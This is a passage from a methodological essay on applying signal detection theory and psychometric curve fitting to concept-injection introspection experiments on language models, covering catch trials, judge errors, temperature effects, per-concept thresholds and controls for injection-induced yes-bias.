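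Those grounds favour more catch trials than most studies run. With n injection trials and N catch trials, and φ for the height of the bell curve, the variance of d′ is approximately

H(1 − H) / (n·φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (N·φ(z(F))²)

For H = 20%, F = 1% and 100 trials of each kind, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 0.14. The approximation is rough with only one expected false alarm, but it shows that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the catch trials. A sensible default is to run several hundred trials of each kind, in equal numbers, because this bounds F tightly and avoids the spurious d′ in the last column of the table.

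Each prompt needs its own catch trials, because the false-alarm rate can depend on the wording. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared seven versions of the prompt on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Three of them, including the standard one, produced no false alarms in either model. A version that described injections as "on the tip of your tongue" and one that never mentioned injections produced more false alarms and fewer hits in both models. Catch trials should also match injection trials in small details. For example, the same study varied the trial number in the question to get several replies for each concept, so its catch trials should use the same range of numbers. Catch trials should also run through the injection code with α = 0, in case the code itself changes something.

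Repeating one catch prompt a hundred times estimates the false-alarm rate for that prompt only. Lederman and Mahowald varied their catch trials in a priming experiment by replacing the model's scripted "Ok." with a concept word such as "Bread." This put an unexplained word in the conversation without injecting a concept. Neither model gave a false alarm, which suggests that an oddity in the text isn't enough to make a model answer yes.

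Sampling settings can change both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Hautus assumes that an observed rate of zero is an accident of sampling, because hardly any observer is perfect. This also holds for a language model sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, since every token has some probability and the true F is therefore above zero. But Lederman and Mahowald sampled with top-p at 0.8, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 80%. If the words that open a denial already reach 80%, the sampler can never draw "Yes" at that point. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 15% could then have a false-alarm rate of exactly zero, and running more catch trials would not reveal this. Truncation also removes hits, so temperature 1 without truncation is the better choice for a detection experiment.

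The choice of random seeds, which fix the random numbers used to pick tokens, can also skew the results. Lederman and Mahowald used a fixed seed for the injection trials and varied seeds for the controls. If a program returns to the same seed before every trial, every trial uses the same random numbers, and one unusual draw at the first token can push many answers in the same direction. A better design pairs each injection trial with a catch trial that has the same prompt, trial number and seed, and uses a new seed for each pair.

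### Errors of the judge

The counts come from a judge model that reads the replies, such as GPT-4.1-mini in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* or Claude 3 Haiku in Lederman and Mahowald's study. At low false-alarm rates, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If the judge misreads 1% of denials as detections, the model in the worked example appears to give ten false alarms in 1,000 catch trials, and d′ falls from 2.46 to about 1.5. If the judge misses 10% of the real detections, d′ falls by only 0.07. A person should therefore read every apparent false alarm, which takes little work because there are few.

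There is little published evidence on how accurate such judges are. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used a judge to sort replies to safe and unsafe requests into six kinds, and computed d′ and c for refusals with the log-linear rule. Across three wordings of the judge's instructions, the average kappa was 0.747, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The final labels matched one human rater's on 72 of 105 replies, a kappa of 0.564. Sorting replies into yes and no should be easier than sorting them into six kinds, but these results show that a judge's labels can be fairly consistent across wordings and still differ from a person's.

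Scoring needs an explicit rule for incoherent replies, because strong injections produce them and catch trials almost never do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* counts an incoherent reply as a no, while Lederman and Mahowald leave such replies out of the calculation. If a model gives 20 detections, 40 denials and 40 incoherent replies, its hit rate is 20% under the first rule and 33% under the second. With no false alarms in 100 catch trials and a log-linear correction, d′ is 1.75 under the first rule and 2.16 under the second.

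The first rule can push H below F. Suppose a model says yes at random on 40% of all trials, and a quarter of its replies under injection are garbled. Its hit rate drops to 30%, so H − F is −10 points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a difference of −11.5 points for one OLMo checkpoint with many false alarms. The scoring rule might account for some of that difference, but the injection might also have a real effect.

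The judge should not be able to tell which trials were injections. Lederman and Mahowald give their judge the target concept along with the reply, but a judge needs the target only to score identification, not detection. An experimenter who uses one prompt for both tasks should assign each catch trial a dummy concept from the same list as the real targets, because a missing target would reveal that no concept was injected.

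### Confidence intervals when concepts repeat

The usual confidence interval for 20 hits in 100 trials, about 13% to 29%, assumes that the trials are independent. Repeated injections of the same concept violate this assumption because some concepts are easier to detect than others. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model detected the easier half of the concepts about 66% of the time and the harder half about 9%. This difference alone implies a correlation ρ of at least 0.35 between two trials with the same concept.

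With m trials per concept, the variance of the hit rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the same correlation held in the worked example, the 95% margin would be about ±8 points for 100 concepts used once each, ±12 for 20 concepts used five times, and ±22 for 5 concepts used twenty times. For a fixed number of trials, it is therefore best to use a new concept on each one. Lederman and Mahowald ran one trial per concept at each layer and strength, so this correlation doesn't affect the variance within a setting, but it does when they average over strengths.

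When concepts do repeat, a clustered bootstrap gives a suitable interval. The experimenter draws concepts at random with replacement, keeps all the trials of each concept drawn, recomputes d′, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) offers bootstrap intervals in the programming language R, but argues for multilevel regression instead. In its simplest form, such a model is

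z(P(yes)) = −k + (d′ + uⱼ)·x

where x is 1 on injection trials and 0 on catch trials, k is the cut-off, and uⱼ is the amount by which concept j is easier or harder than average. With x = 0 the equation gives F, and with x = 1 it gives the hit rate for that concept.

The bootstrap and the regression both fail without warning when there are no false alarms. If the model answers no on all 100 catch trials, every bootstrap sample also contains 100 noes, so the interval reflects none of the uncertainty about F. In the regression, the best-fitting k is infinite, but software may print a large finite number instead. The uncertainty about F therefore has to come from the 3/N bound.

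Clustering also doesn't make different concept lists comparable. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten models on 850 requests and three expensive ones on 28 to 30. When they repeated the analysis on matched subsets, the absolute values of d′ changed. Two models tested on different words may likewise differ in d′ only because one list was easier.

### A minimum report

The right-hand column fills in the worked example, on the assumption that the experimenter used 100 concepts once each and ran 100 catch trials.

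| Item | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Answers on injection trials | 20 yes, 80 no, 0 incoherent |
| Answers on catch trials | 0 yes, 100 no, 0 incoherent |
| Hit rate and 95% interval, clustered if concepts repeat | 20% (13% to 29%) |
| False-alarm rate and 95% upper bound | 0% (at most 3%) |
| H − F | 20 points |
| d′ and c, with the correction | 1.75 and 1.71, log-linear |
| d′ with F at its upper bound | 1.05 |
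| Prompts | Full text, stated injection rate, range of trial numbers |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, no truncation, one new seed per pair of trials |
| Judge | Model, full instructions, rule for incoherent replies, human checks for each trial type |

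## Measuring how detection changes with strength

The 20% hit rate in the worked example holds for one injection strength. A weaker injection would probably have produced fewer hits and a stronger one more, so the figure depends partly on the strength the experimenter chose. Psychophysicists deal with this by measuring the hit rate at several strengths and fitting a curve. The procedure also works for injections, but the curve can fall at high strengths, unlike a listener's, and its slope has different causes.

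### Fitting a psychometric function

In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter chooses a small set of stimulus levels in advance, often five to nine, ranging from one the observer almost never notices to one she almost always notices. The experimenter presents each level many times, in random order, and records the share of yes answers at each. Random order keeps the observer from guessing what comes next. The order doesn't matter for a model that starts a new conversation on every trial, because it has no access to earlier trials.

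The usual formula for the curve is

P(yes) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)·S(α)

where S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A common choice is the logistic curve, written here so that each doubling of the strength counts as one step:

S(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b·log₂(α/θ)))

The formula has four unknowns:

- The guess rate γ is the rate of yes answers at zero strength. In a yes-or-no task, this is the false-alarm rate.
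- The lapse rate λ is the rate of no answers at strengths where the observer should always detect the stimulus. A listener lapses when she sneezes or presses the wrong button.
- The threshold θ is the strength at which the curve is halfway between its floor and its ceiling.
- The slope b sets how fast the curve rises. With b = 2, S is 12% at half the threshold, 50% at the threshold and 88% at twice the threshold.

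In this invented dataset, a model answers 100 trials at each strength, and all its answers are coherent.

| Strength α | 0 (catch trials) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers in 100 trials | 2 | 4 | 12 | 46 | 80 | 88 |

A fitting program finds the four values that make these counts most probable: a guess rate of about 2%, a lapse rate of about 10%, a threshold of 2.0 and a slope of 2.0. The 95% interval for the threshold is about 1.7 to 2.3 if the trials are independent.

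If the experimenter leaves out the lapse rate, the program can fit the 12 misses at strength 8 only by making the curve shallower. The slope then drops to about 1.4 and the threshold rises to about 2.4, although the data are the same.

A report should also define its threshold. The fitted curve is halfway between its lower and upper limits at a strength of 2.0, whereas the model says yes on half of all trials at about 2.1. The difference is small here, but it grows as the guess rate and the lapse rate move further apart. Both definitions depend on the model's general tendency to say yes. To allow for this, an experimenter can report the strength at which d′ reaches 1. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, that requires a hit rate of only 15%, which the model reaches at a strength of about 1.1, roughly half the threshold under either of the other definitions.

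### What the published sweeps cover

Lindsey got his best results at strengths 2 and 4, but noticed that the best strength varied with the concept and that the model missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others. He accepted that misses at low strength could be "below threshold", but thought that misses at an otherwise sufficient strength suggested a more genuine failure of introspection. A psychophysicist would not assume this, because the missed concepts may simply have higher thresholds. A listener with normal hearing likewise needs more intensity to hear a very low note than one in the middle of the piano. Only testing at further strengths could show whether the missed concepts have higher thresholds.

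*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested Gemma3-27B at Lindsey's four strengths, 1, 2, 4 and 8. At layer 37, the detection rate rose from 10.8% at strength 2 to 38.2% at strength 4, with no false alarms. The base model's detection rate stayed at about 40% at strengths 1, 2 and 4, close to its false-alarm rate. A detection rate that stays near the false-alarm rate across several strengths is better evidence that a model isn't detecting anything than a match at one strength, because it also rules out the explanation that the injection was too weak.

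The study also measured how detection changes along an axis other than strength. The researchers averaged the vectors of the concepts that Gemma detected often, averaged those of the concepts it detected rarely, and injected mixtures of the two averages. A mixing value of 0 gave the rarely detected average, and 1 gave the often detected one. Detection followed an S-shaped curve, like an ordinary psychometric function, and crossed 50% at about 1.15, slightly beyond the often detected average. The mixing value changes the vector's direction as well as its length, so 1.15 is a threshold for the kind of content injected, and an experimenter can't convert it into an injection strength.

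Unlike loudness, strength can be negative. Lindsey found that subtracting a concept vector at strength 4 was about as effective as adding one, so a full sweep would have thresholds on both sides of zero.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald tested more strengths over a narrower range. Their five strengths for Qwen run from 3.5 to 6, which is less than one doubling. For Llama, they left strengths 3 to 6 out of the main results because the model detected too few injections there. Leaving them out is a sensible way to find settings worth studying, but it removes the part of the curve where detection begins and raises the average.

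### A predicted threshold

Before measuring the curve, Rivera and Africa predicted that detection would show a sharp threshold as the injection strength α increases. In their analysis, an ideal detector's d′ is α·q, where q = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) measures how far the injected vector v stands out from natural variation. They tested the prediction on a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had trained to detect injections. Detection was near zero below strength 1 and above 90% by strength 2. The training had included strengths from 0.5 to 16, so a lack of training on weak injections doesn't explain why the model missed them.

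Their formula fits this result, but it doesn't predict a sudden jump. For a detector with cut-off k,

P(yes) = Φ(α·q − k)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Suppose that "near zero" means 5% at strength 0.5, and that detection reaches 90% at strength 2. Solving for the two unknowns gives q = 1.95 and k = 2.62. The false-alarm rate would then be 0.4%, which is compatible with the trained model's reported rate of zero. At strength 1, the formula gives a detection rate of 25%. So the predicted curve is smooth, and it looks sharp mainly because the cut-off is strict.

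When the horizontal axis counts doublings, a larger q in this formula moves the whole curve to the left without changing its shape, which depends only on k. The curve's steepness therefore measures how strict the cut-off is, and its position depends on both q and k.

Many other accounts of detection also predict an S-shaped curve, so a rise between strengths 1 and 2 is weak evidence for this one. A more demanding test would measure q for each concept and check whether concepts with a larger q have proportionally lower thresholds. The result also comes from a model trained to detect injections. Before training, the same Gemma model detected none of them, so we can't infer the thresholds of ordinary chat models from its threshold after training.

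### Detection rises and then falls

As injection strength increases, the detection rate can rise and then fall, because the vector acts on the same network that has to write the answer. In a hearing test, the curve levels off at the top because the listener can still report a very loud tone. With a strong injection of "dust", Lindsey's model replied "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if describing its surroundings. At still higher strengths, replies often became garbled.

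The yes rate is thus the product of two curves:

P(yes) = C(α)·D(α)

C is the share of answers that are coherent, and D is the share of coherent answers that claim a detection. C falls as the injection gets stronger. Another invented example shows how much C and D can differ.

| Strength α | Coherent answers in 100 trials | Yes answers | Yes rate, all trials | Yes rate, coherent answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
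| 2 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 80 | 32 | 32% | 40% |
| 8 | 40 | 20 | 20% | 50% |

When all answers are counted, the model answers yes equally often at strengths 2 and 8. If the experimenter discards the 60 incoherent answers at strength 8, the rate there becomes 50%. Detection peaks at strength 4 if incoherent answers are counted, but is still improving at 8 if they are discarded. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* counts them and Lederman and Mahowald discard them, so their curves could have different shapes even for the same model.

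Lederman and Mahowald justify their rule by saying that incoherent answers are uninformative about introspection. That is true of each answer, but the detection rate among the coherent answers represents all trials only if the model would have detected the discarded injections equally often. The detection rate at strength 8 would be 20% if the model had noticed none of the 60 discarded injections and 80% if it had noticed all of them. There is also reason to expect a biased selection, because the concepts that leave the model coherent at high strength may be those whose vectors disturb it least. The rates at strengths 2 and 8 would then describe different sets of concepts. The problem can be severe, because they required only 5% of answers to be coherent. With 821 concepts, the rate at one layer and strength could be based on about 41 answers.

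The range between the first detections and the loss of coherence can be narrow. Llama detected fewer than a quarter of injections at strength 6, even at its best layer, and was almost completely incoherent at strength 11. By contrast, the pressure at which sound becomes painful is roughly a million times that of the faintest audible sound.

Training can widen the range of strengths at which a model stays coherent. Rivera and Africa injected vectors for wrong answers while models answered factual questions. At strength 32, 55% of the answers from the ordinary Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent, while models trained to detect injections stayed fluent, though they disproportionately gave the wrong answers that the vectors encoded. Other changes can narrow the range. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used strength 2 for a Gemma variant with its refusal behavior removed, because that variant lost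 coherence at higher strengths. Two versions of a model tested at the same strength may therefore be at different points on their curves, with detection still rising in one and already falling in the other.

The experimenter should plot the rates of yes, no and incoherent answers as three separate curves. The psychometric function can then be fitted only to strengths at which enough answers are coherent, for example at least 95%. The experimenter should set this limit before looking at the detection rates. Fitting all strengths would treat incoherent answers as lapses, and the drop in yes answers at the highest strengths would distort the threshold and the slope.

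### What the slope measures

When there is more noise in a listener's ears and brain, a tone must be stronger before she hears it reliably, and her detection curve is shallower. Psychophysicists therefore interpret the curve's slope as a measure of internal noise.

A model with a fixed prompt, vector and strength has almost no such noise. It computes practically the same probability of "Yes" every time, and its answers vary because the program draws tokens at random. Suppose that the first word settles the answer and that the only candidates are "Yes" and "No". The probability of yes then depends on the logit difference Δ, which is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", and on the sampling temperature T:

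P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

If Δ grows by an amount a with each doubling of the strength and reaches zero at θ, this is exactly the logistic curve S, with a slope of

b = a/T

So the experimenter partly sets the slope by choosing the temperature. Lederman and Mahowald sampled at 0.7 and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* sampled at 1, so a model with identical logits would have a 43% steeper curve in the first study. As T approaches zero, the curve becomes a step, with only noes below θ and only yeses above it. This step means only that the program always picks the more likely token, whereas a step in a listener's curve would mean that they heard without noise. The 50% point stays at θ at every temperature, so it is safer to compare than the slope.

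Most published rates pool many concepts, and this flattens the curve for a different reason. If each concept had a step at its own threshold, the pooled yes rate at a given strength would be the share of concepts whose thresholds lie below it. The pooled curve would rise gradually even though no concept's curve did. More generally, if each concept's curve is a cumulative bell curve with spread s, and the thresholds vary between concepts with standard deviation τ, the pooled curve has a spread of

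√(s² + τ²)

With s = 0.3 doublings and τ = 0.9, the pooled spread is 0.95, about three times that of any single concept. The shallow slope mostly reflects differences between the concepts in the word list, so it should not be read as internal noise. Pooling also makes the lapse rate ambiguous. The 10% lapse rate in the invented dataset could mean that the model misses one in ten strong injections of any concept, or that it never detects one concept in ten.

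The text of the prompt also adds variation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ran 100 trials for each concept, ten with each trial number from 1 to 10 in the prompt. Detection rose slightly with the trial number, but the ranking of the concepts stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Some numbers outside this range caused false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples. Errors by the judge also add some noise.

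### Every concept sometimes, or some concepts always

A pooled detection rate of 20% could mean that the model detects every concept on 20% of trials, or that it always detects a fifth of the concepts and never detects the rest. In the first case, the same unreliable process operates on every trial, and repeating the question would eventually catch almost any injection. In the second case, repeating the question would not help, and researchers would need to explain how the detected concepts differ from the others.

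A pooled detection rate of 20% could come from a model that detects every concept 20% of the time, or from one that always detects a fifth of the concepts and never detects the rest. An experimenter can tell these cases apart only by testing each concept more than once. With ten trials per concept, the first model will miss about 11% of the concepts on every trial and will almost never detect a concept all ten times. The second will detect 20% of the concepts all ten times and the other 80% never. With one trial per concept, the two models produce the same data. Using a new concept on every trial therefore gives the tightest estimate of the pooled rate for a fixed number of trials, but it can't show how detection varies across concepts.

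Gemma3-27B falls between these extremes. Across the 500 concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, at layer 37 and strength 4, the mean detection rate was 38.2% and the median 30%. The model detected 55 concepts on at least 90% of trials and never detected 63 others. If every concept had a true rate of 38.2%, nearly all the measured rates would fall between about 24% and 53%. The concepts clearly differ in how often the model detects them, and the mean describes few of them well.

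Gemma detected garlic on all 100 trials, chocolate on 99% and trees on 97%, but never silk, mirrors or irony. The researchers describe the easily detected concepts as concrete, distinctive and rich in sensory detail. Those it never detected included abstractions such as karma and skepticism, but also ordinary objects such as pillows. In Lindsey's experiments, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as justice and betrayal. His score also required the model to name the concept, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to expect the same words to be easy for every model.

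In Gemma, differences in vector length explain very little of why some concepts are detected more often than others, even though a raw multiplier gives longer vectors a stronger injection. The lengths varied by about 21% around their mean, and longer vectors were detected slightly less often (a rank correlation of −0.15). The correlation became slightly positive once the researchers controlled for the direction that best separated the two groups' averages. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would therefore not have made the concepts equally detectable.

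### Temperature as a change of criterion

Temperature seems a convenient way to shift a model's criterion, as payoffs shift a listener's, because it changes how readily the model picks an unlikely answer without changing the scores it assigns to the possible answers. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this idea on factual questions, without injections. He preregistered his hypotheses and asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the same number of questions, 8,000 at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials.

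He treated correct answers as signal and wrong answers as noise. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. He measured sensitivity by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher evidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. If temperature moved only the criterion, the AUROC would stay the same.

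The criterion moved, but the AUROC also rose with temperature for all three models on both sets of questions, by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures. Cacioli had set 0.016 as the largest change that would still count as constant. Accuracy fell in every case (for example, from 59.2% to 33.6% for the base version of Llama 3 8B on one question set), so the models hadn't become more knowledgeable.

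Cacioli explains that changing a model's temperature may change the answer it writes, whereas changing a listener's criterion doesn't change the tone she hears. Temperature therefore changes which trials count as signal and which as noise. It also spreads out the log-probabilities, which separates correct answers from wrong ones more clearly. In a human check, his scoring missed about 30% of the correct answers. The absolute values are therefore uncertain, but the rise in AUROC is too consistent to be explained by scoring errors.

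An injection experiment avoids part of this problem, because the experimenter decides which trials contain an injection, whatever the temperature. But changing the temperature still changes measured sensitivity as well as the criterion. For example, if a model's logit difference is −1 on injection trials and −5 on catch trials, the formula for P(yes) gives a hit rate of 27% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7% at temperature 1, for a d′ of 1.9. At temperature 2, the rates are 38% and 7.6%, and d′ drops to 1.1. The criterion c also falls, from 1.5 to 0.9. The logit differences are the same at both temperatures, but dividing them by a larger number brings them closer together. Studies that sample at different temperatures can therefore report different sensitivities for the same model.

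### Fitting a curve for each concept

Since concepts differ so much, the experimenter should measure each concept at every strength and fit the curves separately or in one hierarchical model. A reasonable design uses 50 concepts, six strengths, each about 1.4 times the last, and 20 trials for each combination of concept and strength. The experimenter should use a pilot run to choose strengths that range from where the model detects almost nothing to where its answers first become incoherent. This design takes 6,000 injection trials, about a tenth of Lederman and Mahowald's sweep on Qwen, plus several hundred catch trials. All concepts can share one guess rate, because nothing is injected in a catch trial.

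Twenty trials leave a standard error of up to 11 percentage points on each rate, so the separate curves will be rough. A hierarchical fit makes better use of the data. Cacioli suggests hierarchical models for estimating sensitivity and bias across several conditions at once, and the same approach suits concepts. It gives concept j its own threshold θⱼ,

P(yes) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)·S(α; θⱼ, b)

and assumes that the values of log₂θⱼ follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. The program estimates all the thresholds together, so a concept with few or erratic answers gets an estimate closer to the average. The result contains both a typical threshold, 2^m, and the variation between concepts, τ, which a pooled curve would have mixed into its slope.

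A single bell curve would fit the thresholds of Gemma's concepts badly if some of the concepts it never detected at strength 4 can't be detected at any strength. In that case, the experimenter can add a parameter for the share of concepts that have no threshold. If the model becomes incoherent before an individual concept's curve reaches its halfway point, the experimenter should record "no threshold below strength 8", if 8 was the last usable strength. A fitting program will often estimate a threshold anyway, such as 40, but the model couldn't have written an answer at that strength.

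## Checking whether the injection itself pushes the model toward yes

The hit rates in the preceding sections count as detection only if the injected vector doesn't directly raise the score for "Yes" whatever the question. A hearing test would have a similar problem if the trials with a tone, and only those, came with a drug that made the listener more likely to say yes.

Catch trials can't reveal whether the injection itself pushes the model toward yes, because they contain no injection, and any such push inflates the measured d′. Suppose the vector lowers the model's cut-off k by b on injection trials only. If d′ is the model's true sensitivity, z(H) becomes d′ + b − k, while z(F) is still −k. The experimenter reports the difference, d′ + b, as sensitivity. A model that detects nothing but gets a push of 1.5 therefore has the same score as a model with a true d′ of 1.5 and no push.

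### Subtracting the shift on a control question

To measure how far the injection itself pushes the model toward yes, the experimenter adds the same vector at the same layer and strength, then asks a control question whose answer is no, such as "Is the Earth flat?" An injected concept such as bread is irrelevant to the shape of the Earth, so any shift toward yes is an estimate of the direct push.

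The experimenter should measure both movements as changes in the logit difference Δ:

net shift = [Δ_det(injected) − Δ_det(none)] − [Δ_ctrl(injected) − Δ_ctrl(none)]

where "det" stands for the detection question and "ctrl" for the control question. If the vector adds the same amount to both, the net shift is zero.

An injection can push the model toward yes without visibly changing how often it answers yes. In this invented example, the injection adds 3 to both logit differences, and the model answers with a single word at temperature 1.

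| Question | Δ without injection | Δ with injection | Yes rate without | Yes rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | −2 | +1 | 12% | 73% |
| Plain falsehood | −10 | −7 | 0.005% | 0.09% |

The yes rate rises by 61 points on the detection question and by less than a tenth of a point on the control question about a falsehood, even though the net shift is zero and the model has detected nothing. The rise is larger on the detection question only because its yes rate started closer to 50%. An experimenter who asked the control question 100 times under injection would probably not see a single yes, and might wrongly conclude that the vector has no general effect on yes answers.

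Injection didn't raise the rate of yes answers to Lindsey's unrelated questions. This rules out an injection that makes the model agree to everything, but not one that shifts it toward yes by a few logits. Claude Opus 4.1's false-alarm rate could have been as high as 3%, a logit difference between yes and no of about −3.5. A shift of 2.1 would raise that rate to 20%. The same shift would move the logit difference for a falsehood from −10 to −7.9, where the model still says yes only about once in 2,700 answers. Lindsey reported only answer rates for these questions, so a reader can't check how far the logits moved.

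### Small models in which no net shift remains

In *Introspection or confusion?*, Victor Godet compared the logit differences in Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409, a model with 22 billion parameters. He injected the difference between the model's activations for a greeting in capitals and for the same greeting in ordinary type. As he raised the injection strength, the logit difference moved toward yes on the detection question and followed the same pattern on "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" At a strength of about 6, the model answered yes to the detection question and no to the arithmetic question, as in the example above. The two questions also had matching patterns across layers, and Godet reports the same effect in smaller Qwen and Llama models.

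Godet added the vector at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes its answer, so any direct push toward yes had the shortest path to the output. He also used only one main vector and one control question. A commenter repeated the test on two Gemma 2 models with vectors for single words and got mixed results. For "sandwich", the answer to the detection question moved toward yes well before the answer to the control did, while for "water" the two curves stayed closer together. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, showed clear separation in more cases. An average over concepts could hide this variation, so the net shift is worth computing for each concept.

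Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, made a more systematic comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They injected ten concepts into a single sentence at eight layers and five strengths, and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there. As controls, they asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At layer 0 and strength 5, the injection raised the logit difference by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the control. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the detection shift minus the control shift averaged −0.01 with a spread of 0.03, and the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

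Before making this comparison, Hahami and colleagues scored detection relative to the model's usual preference for no, and got an accuracy of 97.3% at layer 0 and strength 5. The logit difference was −3.96 without an injection, and the rise of 3.19 brought it to −0.77, so on average the model still favored no even in the condition where it seemed to detect almost every injection.

Their figures support the claimed shift toward yes on any question only for the two earliest layers they tested. From layer 8 onward, the injection moved the answers to both questions slightly toward no, by 0.1 to 0.4 logits on average. Those injections may just have been weak relative to the activations, since the vectors had lengths of 1 to 5 at every layer and activations usually grow longer in later layers. The result is most convincing at layer 0, where the vector had a large effect on both answers and subtracting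 one effect from the other left nothing. Even there, the result applies only to the yes-or-no answer, because the same model could often pick out which of ten sentences contained the vector.

### Two readings of the same correlation

Hahami, Sinha and Jain, three members of the group, reported this result again in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a paper on training models to detect injections. They draw opposite conclusions from the result in the main text and in Appendix B. In the main text, they report a correlation of 0.999 and a net shift of −0.006 ± 0.033 over 40 combinations of layer and strength, and conclude that a general bias toward yes explains the whole effect. In Appendix B, they report the same figures for a different design, in which the control question is whether 1+1=3, the layers are 3, 6 and 9, and the strengths run from 5 to 250. There they conclude that the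 model's yes answers show "genuine sensitivity to the injected activation pattern".

In the main text, −0.006 is the detection shift minus the control shift, but in the appendix it is the signal on the control question alone. The appendix probably repeats the main result under a mistaken interpretation. Its reading requires the control answer to stay almost unchanged while the detection answer shifts. A typical activation at layer 2 of this model has a length of about 2.5, so a vector of length 250 at layer 3 would overwhelm the residual stream and could hardly leave any answer unchanged to within a few hundredths of a logit. It would also be a strange coincidence for 12 combinations with another control question to reproduce the earlier figures to the third decimal. The main text's reading is the one to use, and it agrees with *Detecting the Disturbance*.

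The evidence against detection is the net shift of zero. The correlation alone cannot distinguish between the two interpretations. If the shift on the detection question were always exactly twice the shift on the control question, the correlation would be 1, but half of the detection shift would remain after subtracting the control shift.

### When the push depends on the starting point

Subtraction works if the vector adds the same number of logits to every question. In *Introspection or entropy?*, Agastya Sridharan (2026) tested 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths, and found that the number often varies between questions. The net shift averaged +0.013 logits across models, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to +0.16, but individual models ranged from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion. Because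 the models differ this much, the near-zero average doesn't show that any particular model fails to detect injections.

Sridharan then plotted each question's shift against its logit difference without an injection. Questions that started with a strong no moved furthest toward yes. Sridharan also tested questions whose correct answer is yes, such as "Is the Earth round?", and in several models the injection moved these toward no. The vector therefore seems to shrink logit differences toward zero, which makes the model less certain of either answer. Godet had proposed the same explanation, but some models don't fit it well. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters, for example, became more inclined to say yes to the questions whose correct answer is yes.

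Subtracting the control question's shift from the detection question's shift can mislead in either direction because of shrinkage. Suppose the injection halves every logit difference and the model detects nothing. A detection question that starts at −4 moves up by 2. A control question that starts at −10 moves up by 5, which gives a net shift of −3, while one that starts at −1 moves up by 0.5, which gives +1.5. So the choice of control question decides whether the model seems to detect the injection. For the same reason, large net shifts for single models, positive or negative, are hard to interpret.

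An experimenter can avoid this by choosing control questions that start near the detection question. Another way is to ask many control questions with a wide range of starting points, and fit a curve f that predicts the shift from the starting point. The net shift is then

net shift = [Δ_det(injected) − Δ_det(none)] − f(Δ_det(none))

In the example, f predicts a rise of 2 for a question that starts at −4, so the net shift is correctly zero. The vector's side effects vary with layer and strength, so each combination needs its own curve.

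In a comment on Sridharan's post, a member of the Pearson-Vogel group raised another objection. Sridharan's vectors stayed active until the end of the answer, which the commenter argued adds noise to the logits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had removed the vector before asking their question, and their results fit neither a uniform push nor simple shrinkage. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability of yes on the detection question from 0.8% to 39.9%. *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a summary of the work, reports this as a shift of 4.4 logits.

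Injection raised the detection question's logit difference from about −4.8 to about −0.4. A uniform push toward yes can't explain this, because adding 4.4 to every question would take an evenly balanced one from 50% to 99%, and the group's ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by at most 8 percentage points. Shrinking every logit difference by the same proportion can't explain it either. That would bring a plain falsehood from −10 to about −0.9, where the model would say yes 30% of the time, but the group's plain falsehoods moved by less than 0.2 percentage points.

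The results on four of the control questions are a problem for this conclusion. These questions have definite answers that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection shifted the model's answers to them toward yes by up to 25.8 points, and under several of the prompts the shift was larger than on the detection question. An injection can therefore make yes considerably more likely on some questions that have nothing to do with the model's internal state. With only four such questions, it isn't clear what makes a question susceptible to this shift.

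### Controls that resemble the detection question

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald first repeated Lindsey's control with 20 plain questions, with 750 injection trials per question in each model. Without an injection, Llama 3.1 405B answered no to 19 of the questions. Under injection, its yes rate stayed below 1% on 18 of those and reached 11.2% on the question about snakes' eyelids. Qwen3-235B answered no to 18 questions without an injection. Under injection, its yes rate stayed below 3% on 17 of those and reached 22.7% on "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which may be related to this model's tendency to guess "apple" when it names the wrong concept.

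For these questions, they also examined the ratio of the probability of yes to that of no at the models' intermediate layers. The injection mostly left this ratio at or below its normal level. On detection trials, the ratio rose well above normal, even when the model went on to answer no. These ratios are stronger evidence than the yes rates that the effect depends on the question, because a small push toward yes should raise the ratio even when it is too weak to change the answer.

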